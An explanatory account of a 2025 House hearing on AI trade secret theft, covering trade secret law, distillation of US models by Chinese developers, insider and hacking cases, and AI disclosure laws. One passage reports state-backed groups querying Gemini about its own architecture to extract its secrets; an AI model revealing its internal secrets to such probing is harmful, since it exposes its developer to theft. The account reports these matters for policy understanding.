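# "Protecting Our Edge: Trade Secrets and the Global AI Arms Race": the House Judiciary hearing of May 2025

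## How the hearing came about and the trade secret law behind it

A subcommittee of the US House of Representatives held the hearing "Protecting Our Edge: Trade Secrets and the Global AI Arms Race" on Wednesday 7 May 2025. The hearing dealt with the theft of trade secrets from American artificial intelligence companies, chiefly by China, and the risk that new disclosure rules for AI might expose the same secrets. Darrell Issa, a California Republican, chaired it. Hank Johnson, a Georgia Democrat, was the ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. According to the official transcript, the House Judiciary Committee's *Protecting Our Edge* (2025), the session ran from 10:00 to 11:44 a.m. Five witnesses gave short statements, and nine members questioned them.

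Benjamin Jensen directs the Futures Lab at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and teaches at Marine Corps University. John Villasenor, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, works across engineering, law and public policy, and spoke only for himself. Christopher Mohr is president of the Software and Information Industry Association, a trade body with more than 350 member companies, and spoke for businesses that own trade secrets. Helen Toner was then director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). She had sat on the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, from 2021 to 2023. Issa left that out when he introduced her, but CSET's *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary* includes it. Her board service is relevant because OpenAI had a grievance against the Chinese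 developer DeepSeek.

The fifth witness, Nicholas Andersen, was president of Invictus International Consulting, which provides technical services for national security systems, and had held senior cybersecurity posts in the first Trump administration. The official record spells his surname both "Anderson" and "Andersen"; *Written Testimony of Nicholas Andersen* (Andersen, 2025) uses "Andersen".

A subcommittee hearing mainly collects testimony. The House Judiciary Committee's *Rules of Procedure* (2025) allow a subcommittee to hold hearings, receive evidence and report to the full committee. It cannot find anyone guilty of theft or change the law, which requires a bill to pass both chambers. The five witnesses testified under oath, so they risked a perjury charge for a deliberate lie, but not for an honest mistake or an overconfident opinion. With five minutes of questions per member, many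 strong claims passed without a follow-up.

After the hearing, members could also send witnesses written questions, known as questions for the record. Issa sent some to every witness except Toner. In *Questions for the Record from Representative Darrell Issa for Dr. Benjamin Jensen*, Issa (2025) asked, for instance, what data poisoning is (roughly, planting corrupted data where a thief will take it) and whether such tricks had ever discouraged theft for long. The document list in the House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *Protecting Our Edge* includes answers from Andersen, Mohr and Villasenor but none from Jensen.

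### The subcommittee and its hearing of 2023

The subcommittee's full name is the Subcommittee on Courts, Intellectual Property, Artificial Intelligence, and the Internet. "Artificial Intelligence" was added in the 119th Congress, which began in January 2025. The addition has limited significance, because the committee's rules do not mention AI by name in the subcommittee's remit, which covers patents, copyright, trademarks, trade secrets, "emerging technologies" and the running of the federal courts. The same rules do name AI regulation in the remits of two other subcommittees. Jensen and Andersen both addressed their written statements to the subcommittee under its old name.

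The House Judiciary Committee had already proposed that this subcommittee examine both the Defend Trade Secrets Act and the law on AI, in a February 2025 draft of its *Authorization and Oversight Plan for the 119th Congress* (2025). Immigration and the federal criminal code belong to other subcommittees, but members still spent a fair part of the hearing on visas.

Issa and Johnson had already led a hearing on Chinese theft of intellectual property, cybersecurity and AI on 19 October 2023, the third in a series on competition with China. Its transcript, the House Judiciary Committee's *IP and Strategic Competition with China* (2023), lists Jensen as one of four witnesses. The others came from CSET, the AI data company Scale AI and the security company CrowdStrike. The opening statements treated AI mainly as a tool for theft. Issa warned that the Chinese government would use it to steal intellectual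 property and break through existing cyber defences, while Johnson mentioned stolen American AI technology only as one item in a list. By the May 2025 hearing, members feared the theft of AI itself.

### What counts as a trade secret, and what counts as stealing one

Federal law sets two conditions for a trade secret, which Villasenor (2025) quoted in full in *Trade Secrets and the Global AI Arms Race*. The owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret, and the information must have economic value because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Almost any business, scientific or technical information can qualify, and the usual example is the formula for Coca-Cola. Because both conditions must be met, a company that left such a formula on an open website would lose its protection however valuable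 the formula was, and a company cannot make common knowledge a trade secret by guarding it.

The owner of a trade secret has a case only if somebody misappropriated it, which means acquiring, using or disclosing it wrongfully. *Written Testimony of Christopher A. Mohr* (2025) lists the improper means as theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage, and breaking a duty of confidence or inducing someone else to break one. A company that uses a secret knowing that another person stole it is also liable.

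Several layers of law apply these ideas, and state law is the oldest. Judges developed it case by case. In 1979 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, published the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, and it revised the act in 1985. Every state except New York and North Carolina has enacted a version.

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 made two kinds of trade secret theft federal crimes. The first is stealing a trade secret while knowing or intending that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agents. The second is stealing one for the economic benefit of anyone but the owner, whether or not a foreign government is involved. The difference matters in cases about China, because proving that an engineer took files to a Chinese employer does not prove that the engineer meant to help the Chinese state. Both offences cover conduct abroad if some part of the crime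 took place in the United States.

Until 2016, companies suing over trade secret theft had to rely mainly on state law. The Defend Trade Secrets Act, passed that year, lets owners sue in federal court if the secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce. They can still bring state claims too.

The main international rule is Article 39 of TRIPS, the 1994 intellectual property agreement that binds every member of the World Trade Organization, including China. Much like American law, it protects information that is secret, commercially valuable because it is secret, and subject to reasonable steps to keep it secret. Members must let owners stop others from getting such information "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices". China is therefore already legally required to give American companies roughly the protection they have at home. Mohr told the subcommittee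 that the United States lacked a way to make China respect companies' legal rights, and that the rights themselves were not the problem.

None of these laws gives an owner the sole right to an idea. As Mohr acknowledged, an owner has no claim against a competitor who buys a product, takes it apart and works out how it was made. Trade secret law grew out of the rules against unfair competition, so whether a rival has done wrong depends on how it got the information, and getting it by honest work is not unfair. Allowing reverse engineering also gives companies a reason to use patents. If secrecy alone blocked it, a company could hold a monopoly for ever without publishing anything, and few would bother with a patent, which expires.

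Employees are similarly free to use their skills at a new job. Villasenor gave the example of an engineer who has spent five years designing algorithms for one company. The engineer may not take those algorithms to another company but may use the skill gained in designing them to write new ones there. Villasenor thought this freedom was part of why the American industry is healthy, and he warned against companies claiming too much as secret.

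### The secrets inside an AI company

Model weights are the most obvious target for theft. They are the numbers, fixed by training, that make up a finished model, and anyone who has the file can run the model. Toner (2026) put the file for a leading model at several terabytes in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, which she adapted from her House testimony a year earlier. Its size makes the file awkward but possible to smuggle out, and a successful thief would skip months of research and tens or hundreds of millions of dollars in training costs.

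Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished knowledge of how to design and train a model, are much smaller. Toner noted that one may fit in a single sentence of an internal message, or be remembered by a researcher who changes jobs. A company can monitor its network for a transfer of several terabytes, but it has few similar ways to detect the leak of a sentence.

Mohr's list also includes training data, whose value lies less in the raw text than in how a company has chosen, cleaned and labelled it. It covers training methods too, down to settings such as the learning rate, which governs how far the model adjusts at each step. The last item is what lawyers call negative know-how, the record of experiments that failed. Each failed run may have used a good deal of computing time, and a competitor who knows which approaches failed can spend its money on others.

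AI also creates a problem that older trade secret cases did not raise, because a system may adapt until it runs an algorithm that nobody at the company understands. Villasenor thought the company could still own that algorithm as a trade secret. He imagined a disloyal employee who has the system print out a description of its algorithm, leaves without reading it, studies it later and builds a rival product. It would be absurd, he argued, if the first company had no claim merely because no human knew the secret when the employee took it. The statute fits his reading, since its test is what outsiders know and it does not require the owner to understand the secret. Suing would be harder, because the company would first have to learn the algorithm well enough to describe it in enough detail for the court and the defendant to know what the case was about.

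Companies could seek patents on some of this but often prefer not to. A patent requires the inventor to publish the invention, which lets competitors in other countries read it. Trade secret protection needs no application and covers things a patent does not, such as datasets and abstract methods. When Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, asked about this at the hearing, Villasenor answered that "you can't just get a patent on a million lines of source code".

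A trade secret, however, permanently loses its protection once it becomes public, whereas a patent still binds competitors after everyone has read it. Andersen concluded that trade secrets are only as safe as the systems and people guarding them.

A developer may call its model "open" because anyone can download the weights, but keep the training data, source code and training methods secret. Villasenor described openness as a spectrum and doubted that more than a handful of for-profit companies would ever release everything.

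### Distillation and the arrival of DeepSeek-R1

Distillation means training one AI model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the teacher). Suppose a developer wants a small model that is good at school algebra. It sends 100,000 problems to a large model and saves the worked solutions. It then trains the small model on these problems and solutions, adjusting its weights until its solutions are close to the teacher's. The developer has seen only the teacher's solutions, not its weights or training data.

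Google researchers developed the method in 2015 for image and speech recognition. At first, the student learned from the probabilities the teacher gave each possible answer, which could show it, for example, that a picture of a dog looked a little like a wolf. With today's language models, the developer more often collects text the teacher has written. Much of this is routine. Google, for example, distils its fast Gemini Flash models from its own larger ones. Disputes arise when the teacher belongs to a competitor and the student's developer reaches it through an API, which lets paying customers' software send requests to a model.

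Existing law fits distillation poorly. Jensen (2025), in *Protecting Our Edge*, pointed out that distillation reproduces what a model can do without copying its code, and that American copyright generally requires a human author, which a chatbot's answers lack. The clearest remaining claim is breach of contract, because OpenAI's terms of service forbid customers to use its outputs to build competing models. Trade secret law might also apply. Paying for access and studying the answers looks like lawful reverse engineering, but a customer who lies about its purpose to get access comes closer to misrepresentation. Toner conceded in 2026 that a developer who recreated a competitor's training data this way might be acquiring a secret by improper means. At the hearing, she and Jensen both called distillation a "legal gray area", though they disagreed about much else on the subject. Mohr's written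 statement stretches the term to include the direct use of another company's code, which is a different and much more serious act.

These issues might have concerned only specialists if DeepSeek had not released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers, in January 2025. R1 caused alarm largely because it seemed so cheap to develop. Jensen cited a training cost of as little as $6 million and contrasted it with reports that "ChatGPT 5" had cost more than $2 billion. The comparison is loose, because the first figure covers computing and the second a whole development budget, and OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5. Still, R1's apparent low cost shook people who had assumed that American money and chips guaranteed a comfortable lead. Issa told the subcommittee that the United States had put close to $1 trillion into AI and China no more than a third of that, but that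 the two countries were level.

Johnson's two opening statements show how the mood had changed. In 2023 he spoke of a consensus that the United States was ahead of most other nations. In 2025 he said that American experts were worried after R1's release, and that many were considering for the first time that their country might be losing.

A House Science subcommittee had already held a hearing, "DeepSeek: A Deep Dive", on 8 April 2025. According to the R Street Institute's *Testimony in Review*, the worry there was what DeepSeek might collect from its American users. A month later, the Judiciary subcommittee turned to what the company might have taken from American competitors. The trade press report *US Congress warns of AI trade secret vulnerability to China* (Robertson, 2025) placed this second hearing in the House's "China Week". In his opening statement, which followed Issa's, Johnson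 cited DeepSeek's claim that it had built R1 faster and more cheaply than American companies build their models, and its critics' claim that it had at the very least broken OpenAI's terms of service to get training data.

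## The allegations of Chinese theft and the evidence for them

Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, asked Jensen whether DeepSeek's progress came from local innovation or from copying and theft. "It's straight-up stealing," he answered. Toner disagreed. According to the House Judiciary Committee's transcript, she said that distillation was common among American developers too, and that it was probably one small part of how DeepSeek built R1. She said DeepSeek's people "were genuinely innovating", but acknowledged that she had no inside information and that OpenAI was still investigating.

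Both witnesses believed that DeepSeek had made some use of OpenAI's models, but they disagreed about how much of R1's quality came from that and how much from DeepSeek's own engineering. Issa had gone further in his opening statement, saying that DeepSeek contained "models that clearly were taken from OpenAI". Nobody offered evidence that DeepSeek had taken the models themselves, and it could not have done so through distillation, which does not give anyone the teacher model's weights.

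### The evidence offered in May 2025

Jensen's main evidence, in his written statement to the House Judiciary Committee, was OpenAI's public accusation that DeepSeek had taken large volumes of output through its API and trained R1 on them. OpenAI was in a position to know, but it was also a competitor with a grievance. Jensen added that Microsoft's security researchers had reportedly noticed unusual data extraction in late 2024 through OpenAI developer accounts with suspected links to DeepSeek, and that OpenAI then blocked the accounts. The Microsoft report was probably the best evidence presented that day, because it concerned traffic that a company can log and the dates fit R1's release in January 2025. But Jensen gave no source for the report, no figure for the volume of data, and no evidence that the data was used in R1.

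Mohr's evidence was weaker. He wrote in his statement that DeepSeek had almost certainly built R1 by "stealing and distilling" the work of American companies. He cited tests in which R1's answers were almost identical to GPT-4's and R1 had produced the sentence "I am also a version of ChatGPT, specifically based on GPT-4." His source for these tests was a discussion on OpenAI's community message board.

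A language model has no access to a record of its own origins. When a user asks what it is, it produces an answer that its training text makes likely. By 2024 the web was full of ChatGPT's answers, many of which mention ChatGPT by name, so a model could sometimes identify itself as ChatGPT even if its developer had never sent OpenAI a question. Mohr seems to have seen this difficulty, since he also wrote of DeepSeek's use of OpenAI data that "it is unclear what data they used and how".

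In a paper on R1 that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek denied having deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs. It acknowledged that the web pages used to train V3, the general-purpose model from which it made R1, contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have learned from them indirectly. That would explain why R1 sometimes called itself ChatGPT, but not the account traffic that Microsoft had reportedly noticed.

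The same paper put the computing cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for V3 itself. The $6 million that Jensen gave as R1's training cost was therefore mostly the cost of V3. A low figure also does not point specifically to theft, because efficient engineering would lower the cost too.

### Distillation in 2026

Early in 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each published an account of Chinese firms distilling their models. Anthropic's was the most detailed. Toner told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that Anthropic had attributed over 16 million exchanges, made through more than 24,000 accounts, to the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. The count depends on Anthropic's own judgement of which exchanges were attempts at distillation.

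Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is about 670 per account. A busy programmer could reach that in a month at 22 exchanges a day, so a single account might look ordinary. If each answer ran to 1,000 words, the three firms would have collected 16 billion words in total. Toner described the text collections used for frontier models as "multi-trillion-word", and 16 billion words is about 0.3% of a five-trillion-word collection. If the answers were five times as long, the share would still be only 1.6%.

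A small share can still matter, because developers train a model in stages. The model first learns language and general knowledge from an enormous quantity of text, much of it ordinary web pages. Later stages use far fewer examples to teach particular skills, such as working through a proof or repairing a program. Good examples are expensive if people have to solve hard problems correctly and write out the steps, but a stronger model can supply them cheaply.

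The Reuters article *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) describes a project that shows how few examples a developer might use. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported selecting about 5,000 answers from o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. They translated these with another OpenAI model and further trained one of Alibaba's models on the resulting 10,750 examples. At 670 exchanges each, eight of the accounts in Anthropic's count could have supplied 5,000 answers. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because a Chinese team pays for one expensive query and can use the answer repeatedly.

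By April 2026 Toner's view of the conduct had hardened. In the House she had described what DeepSeek did as fairly standard practice. In the Senate she said there was "strong evidence" that Chinese companies were using distillation to extract capabilities from American models, and she reported the three American companies' conclusion that this broke their terms of service. Her view of how much distillation helped had hardly changed. She thought it gave a boost, but that several other factors, some legitimate and some not, mattered at least as much, and that it was unlikely to be even the primary reason Chinese developers could follow so closely.

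The US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI took the opposite view that September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development work, not merely a supplement.

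Their stated reason was the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. These show how much the companies wanted the data and are good evidence that Toner's "standard practice" was too mild a description. They are much weaker evidence of how good the models would have been without the data. The most direct test would be to train a model such as R1 twice, once with the American answers and once without, and compare the results. Only its developer has the materials to do that properly.

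The dates also weaken the agencies' case about R1. The agencies list the American models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, and the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI had not released by the time of the hearing. DeepSeek cannot have used GPT-5 to train the R1 that caused the alarm in January 2025, but might have used it for later versions of its models. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, also on the list, did exist early enough. The list omits o1, which would have been an obvious choice for training a reasoning model. These problems don't show that DeepSeek is innocent, but the list is poor support for Jensen's specific claim.

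The agencies called DeepSeek's published cost figure of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data acquired by distillation. The objection is fair if the figure is treated as the full cost of building such a model, since someone else had already paid to develop the teacher models.

Jensen had also told the subcommittee that Beijing was running a coordinated strategy of "State-directed theft and replication". The agencies made a weaker claim, that the campaigns went on "likely with Chinese government awareness". Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. It found that Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but that the government documents contain no instructions for companies to distil American models.

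Some of the best evidence that the practice is widespread comes from Chinese researchers' own papers, which describe it openly. Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. Reuters' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) drew on more than 80 papers and patents to show that military researchers had also trained Chinese systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

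In November 2026, people still disagreed about how much distillation had helped Chinese models. One American official told Reuters that Washington considered industrial-scale distillation the main reason those models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Jensen and Toner had disagreed along similar lines eighteen months earlier. Since then, much more evidence had emerged that distillation was happening, but not much more about what it achieved.

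### Why the law fits distillation badly

Distillation is not in itself illegal. Jensen cited a news report for the White House's view that distillation was a new form of intellectual property theft, but according to the report's headline, technology lawyers thought OpenAI had little legal recourse.

Copyright generally requires a human author. It also puts American AI companies in an awkward position, as Jensen's statement to the House Judiciary Committee indicates. The *New York Times* and others have sued OpenAI for using their work as training data, so a strict rule against training on other people's text without permission might help OpenAI against DeepSeek but would hurt it in those lawsuits.

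Contract law offers a simpler claim, but only against somebody who accepted the contract. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe Chinese companies buying access through "transfer stations", grey-market intermediaries that bypass geographic restrictions and make users hard to trace. An American company would have to prove who was behind an account and then collect damages from a firm in China. It would have no contract with a developer who found the same answers in a dataset somebody else had posted online. Prosecutors also could not bring criminal charges for a breach of contract alone.

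To bring a trade secret claim, the company must identify a secret. It sells its model's answers to anyone who will pay, so it can hardly call a single answer secret. It has a better argument if the answers together reproduce its private training data, a possibility Toner raised.

The company must also show that the distiller used improper means. Reverse engineering is lawful, so much depends on how the distiller got access. A customer who agrees not to build a competing model has not by that agreed to keep the model's answers confidential, and breaking that promise does not clearly breach a duty of secrecy. Opening thousands of accounts under false names looks more like misrepresentation. TRIPS may be more favorable to the American company here, because its definition of dishonest commercial practices, which Mohr quoted in his statement to the House Judiciary Committee, expressly includes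 breach of contract, though the information would still have to be secret.

This uncertainty was visible when American and Chinese officials discussed the matter in Chengdu in July 2026. According to Reuters, the Americans warned that some of the activity could amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where the conduct was theft, but they made no concrete commitments. Their offer bound them to very little because no clear rule defines when distillation becomes theft.

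### Stolen files and hacked networks

The law is much clearer when an employee takes files. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the trial evidence in China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). While at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another, and he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer. He was arrested in March 2024. Much of the material concerned the AI chips Google designs, as Toner noted, so the theft was mainly of hardware secrets.

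Prosecutors charged Ding with stealing trade secrets and with economic espionage, which involves benefiting a foreign government. The charges were pending at the time of the hearing, and Mohr described them in his written statement as an alleged theft "for the Chinese government". In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of both offences. To show his intent, prosecutors had cited investor presentations in which he stressed China's national AI policy. They also cited his application to a Shanghai government talent programme, in which he said he planned to help China obtain internationally competitive computing power.

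On 20 August 2026 the trial judge threw out Ding's espionage convictions, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge upheld the trade secret convictions but ruled that the evidence did not prove intentional collusion with the Chinese government. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding is appealing the remaining convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

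This was the strongest AI case that any witness cited. Mohr also claimed that Ding stole for the Chinese government, but that claim failed in court, which leaves a theft by one employee for his own business. The US government nevertheless imposed sanctions in October 2026 on Ding's company and on four entities belonging to MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up investor, under a 2023 law aimed at foreigners who take part in significant trade secret theft or benefit from it. Beijing strongly objected, as ABC News reported in *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

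Jensen's main example of insider theft came from chipmaking. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the lithography machines that print circuits onto advanced chips. It sued XTAL, a Silicon Valley start-up founded by a former ASML engineer, over stolen trade secrets. In his statement to the House Judiciary Committee, Jensen wrote that ASML won more than $800 million, but that by then people linked to XTAL had taken more than two million lines of code. He connected the stolen material to a related company in China, DJEL, which China later recognised under its "little giants" programme for promising smaller firms. ASML asked its customers not to do business with DJEL.

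The case supports Jensen's point that a large damages award in California may do little to deter a company in China. It is weaker evidence that Beijing directs such thefts. The Chinese government recognised DJEL after an American court had found against XTAL, which suggests that the government did not much mind what had happened but does not show that it ordered the theft.

Outsiders have broken into AI companies too. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. Toner classed this as a theft of algorithmic secrets. She did not attribute it to China, and the *New York Times* report she cited described a similar theft by China only as something people feared could happen. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training datasets to leading American AI companies.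 Toner thought much of it could probably be used to train advanced models. She did not say who the hackers were.

Jensen and Mohr both cited Chinese state hacking groups, although Jensen seems to have confused two of them. He named Salt Typhoon in his oral testimony and Silk Typhoon in his written statement. He wrote that Silk Typhoon had used stolen API keys and other credentials since 2024 to collect data of interest to the Chinese government. According to Mohr, Salt Typhoon carried out one of the largest intrusions ever into American telecommunications networks. Neither witness said these groups had stolen an AI model, and Jensen wrote only that the data they reached "could" help Chinese researchers tailor their own models.

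The closest example to a state attack on AI secrets came from Google, which had reported that more than 20 Chinese-backed groups tried to misuse its Gemini model. One group asked Gemini about the model's own architecture, an unsophisticated attempt at theft. Several witnesses spoke as though there were plenty of public evidence that state hackers had taken frontier AI secrets, but in May 2025 there was little. The lack of evidence is not very reassuring, since a company may not discover a successful intrusion for years and may then keep quiet about it.

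### The estimate of $225–600 billion a year

In his statement to the House Judiciary Committee, Mohr cited the figure most often given for what Chinese intellectual property theft costs Americans, $225–600 billion a year. He attributed it to the US Trade Representative and called it out of date because it comes from 2017, before the spread of large language models.

The range originated with a private panel, the Commission on the Theft of American Intellectual Property, which published it in 2017. It covers theft by every country, although the commission regarded China as the worst offender, and it combines counterfeit goods, pirated software and trade secrets. Trade secrets made up most of the total. The commission calculated that part by taking an earlier study's estimate that trade secret theft costs between 1% and 3% of national output and applying it to the American economy, rather than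 by counting thefts. Because the economy is so large, those percentages alone produce a range of several hundred billion dollars. The figure is therefore too broad to measure Chinese theft, and it contains no separate estimate for AI.

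## What AI companies should disclose and what they may keep secret

In his opening statement, Issa warned that American companies could also lose their secrets if American lawmakers forced them to disclose them. He said that "sweeping AI disclosure mandates in the name of transparency" would discourage innovation and help foreign adversaries who ignore the rules. He called a protective order, in which a judge limits who may see confidential material in a lawsuit, "just a promise" that people had historically broken.

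Johnson agreed that companies need to protect trade secrets. But he called it a "false choice" to say America could succeed only by acting irresponsibly, and he compared AI companies to spring shoots, which grow fast in the shade but come up brittle and prone to disease. He wanted minimum cybersecurity standards, and he asked what transparency other owners of intellectual property need. A newspaper, for example, cannot easily tell whether a company has trained a model on its articles unless the company discloses its training data. Issa was defending the intellectual property of the companies that build models, while Johnson was also defending that of the people whose work goes into them.

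### A database worth stealing

Villasenor gave the most concrete version of Issa's worry. An executive order of October 2023, revoked in January 2025, would have made AI companies report how they protected the weights of certain large models, as well as the location and computing power of their largest computing clusters. Villasenor said state-sponsored hackers would immediately target the government's database of these reports and would probably get in. He noted that in 2015 the public learned that hackers had taken data on 21.5 million people from government computers. Once the state-sponsored hackers knew each company's defences, they could break into the companies themselves and steal trade secrets, even though the order never asked for any.

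How much the hackers would gain depends on how detailed the reports are. A report that a company encrypts its weights and lets only twelve employees handle them would not help an attacker much, but a network diagram with a list of known weaknesses would. The same order asked for safety test results, and Villasenor's argument is weak against reporting those, because learning that a model is good at writing malicious code does not help a hacker steal it. His argument is good against collecting detailed security plans in one place, but much weaker against reporting in general.

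Toner offered a partial reply in her Senate statement of April 2026. She argued that spies can already try to steal sensitive information from the AI companies themselves, so disclosure should be judged by how much risk another copy adds, and a copy in a classified government system adds less than one on a public website. This is a fair point, but a government database would hold every company's information together, so a single break-in could expose all of it.

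In his written statement, Villasenor asked for disclosure rules that companies can obey without putting their trade secrets at risk. When Johnson asked whether disclosure rules could avoid touching trade secrets, he answered that in general they could, though it would depend on the sector. If the government does need a secret, Villasenor wanted it to expressly promise confidentiality. Such a promise has legal weight because the Supreme Court held in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) that business information counts as confidential if its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The promise would help the government refuse a competitor's request for the records, but it would not stop a hacker, so he still wanted such disclosures strictly limited.

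He objected most to rules that require details of a system's inner workings before anyone has found a flaw in it. He pointed out that foreign regulators have less reason than American ones to care whether their rules expose American companies' secrets, a problem that even a perfectly drafted American law would not solve.

### Toner's two lists

In her written statement, which CSET published, Toner argued that the government has a national security interest both in protecting AI companies' secrets and in understanding what the companies are building. She thought it could pursue both and mostly avoid conflict between them.

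At the hearing she listed what most needs protection: the models themselves, the algorithmic secrets behind them, datasets, and what appears in the House Judiciary Committee's transcript as "hard regulated IP", apparently a mishearing of "hardware-related IP". She then listed what most needs disclosure, including the results of tests for capabilities and risks, the goals companies train their models to pursue, how companies manage risk, and data on their own use of AI. She also wanted protection for whistleblowers.

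These lists overlap very little. A test result may show that a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack, but it does not show how to build the model. A document on a model's intended goals might explain how the model should weigh freedom of speech against avoiding hate speech. By 2026, as Toner told the Senate, OpenAI and Anthropic were voluntarily publishing versions of such documents, which suggests they did not expect to lose much by doing so.

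The other items are harder. A full account of a company's risk management would include its security measures, so Villasenor's objection applies here as well. Data on a company's internal use of AI can also be commercially sensitive. If a company reported that AI ran half of its research experiments, competitors would learn something about how fast it was moving. Toner wanted this information disclosed because many researchers fear a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, and she did not want that to happen in secret. Nobody can say in advance what a whistleblower will need to reveal. Toner noted in 2026 that existing law mainly protects people who report illegal acts, so an employee worried about something dangerous but legal has little protection.

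Where the lists overlap, Toner proposed choosing the audience to suit the information. Suppose a company finds that its new model can discover weaknesses in the software that runs power stations. It could tell the public that the model has a dangerous capability and give the technical details only to the government. Independent auditors could check that the company had run the tests it described. They would work in the company's offices under a confidentiality agreement, so the sensitive files would not have to leave. The drawback is that the public would have to trust the auditors.

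A voluntary channel for disclosure to the government already existed. Anthropic (2025) told Congress that in August 2024 it had agreed to let the federal body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation test its models for dangerous capabilities before and after release.

Jensen described a way to learn about models without asking companies for information. His lab tested DeepSeek with 66,000 question-and-answer pairs across 400 foreign policy scenarios and found it prone to escalating conflicts. He thought independent groups should do more of this testing because both governments and companies have reasons to skew the results. But outsiders can test only models they can access, and companies may still be using some of the riskiest ones privately.

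Training data remained the difficult case. When Raskin, the senior Democrat on the full committee, included it among the things Toner wanted disclosed, she said she would not necessarily go that far. Mohr took a firmer position in his statement to the House Judiciary Committee, urging Congress not to require detailed disclosure of training data and to let courts decide, case by case, what a company must reveal. That would protect the companies, but copyright owners would have to sue to find out whether they had a claim.

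### The laws that followed

The House Judiciary subcommittee returned to AI regulation on 18 September 2025 with a hearing titled "AI at a Crossroads: A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?" Eleven days later, California's governor signed SB 53, a transparency law for frontier AI.

SB 53 applies mainly to developers that train very large models and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, a summary of their risk assessments. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The law protects employees who report such risks.

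The law covers much of Toner's disclosure list. Companies have to state a model's intended uses, but they don't have to disclose the goals they train it to pursue or how much of their research is done by AI. The law also doesn't require an independent audit.

SB 53 lets a company redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the material, and keep the full version for five years. The company itself decides what to redact, so it can remove too much, but an investigator can later compare the two versions.

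The law covers Villasenor's example, because the published plan must describe how the company secures the weights of unreleased models. The 2023 order would have put similar information in a government database, whereas California asks for a public version with the sensitive parts removed, which gives hackers less to steal. The summaries about internal use, however, go to a government office. The law exempts them from public records requests and limits which staff may read them, but Villasenor's worry about hackers still applies.

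New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, and both let companies redact trade secrets, but New York gives them only 72 hours to report a safety incident.

California's AB 2013 comes much closer to what Issa and Mohr feared. Since 1 January 2026 it has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. The law has no express exception for trade secrets. Elon Musk's company xAI sued just before it took effect, arguing among other things that California was taking its trade secrets without compensation and forcing it to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, finding that xAI had argued too generally and had not shown that the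 summary would expose any particular secret. The ruling was preliminary and did not settle whether a more detailed disclosure law would be constitutional.

There was still no comparable federal law in the summer of 2026. In April Toner urged the Senate to pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill by Chuck Grassley, the Republican chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee. In July House members including Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would make companies report critical safety incidents to a new undersecretary of commerce. CFO Dive described a similar bill from Nathaniel Moran and Ted Lieu, who sits on Issa's subcommittee. On 31 July Public Citizen complained in *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) that frontier AI companies still faced no legally binding standards for safety or transparency.

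President Trump preferred voluntary arrangements. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In 2026 he signed another order that called for a voluntary framework giving the government early access to frontier models, according to Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*.

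### Secrets that their owners do not understand

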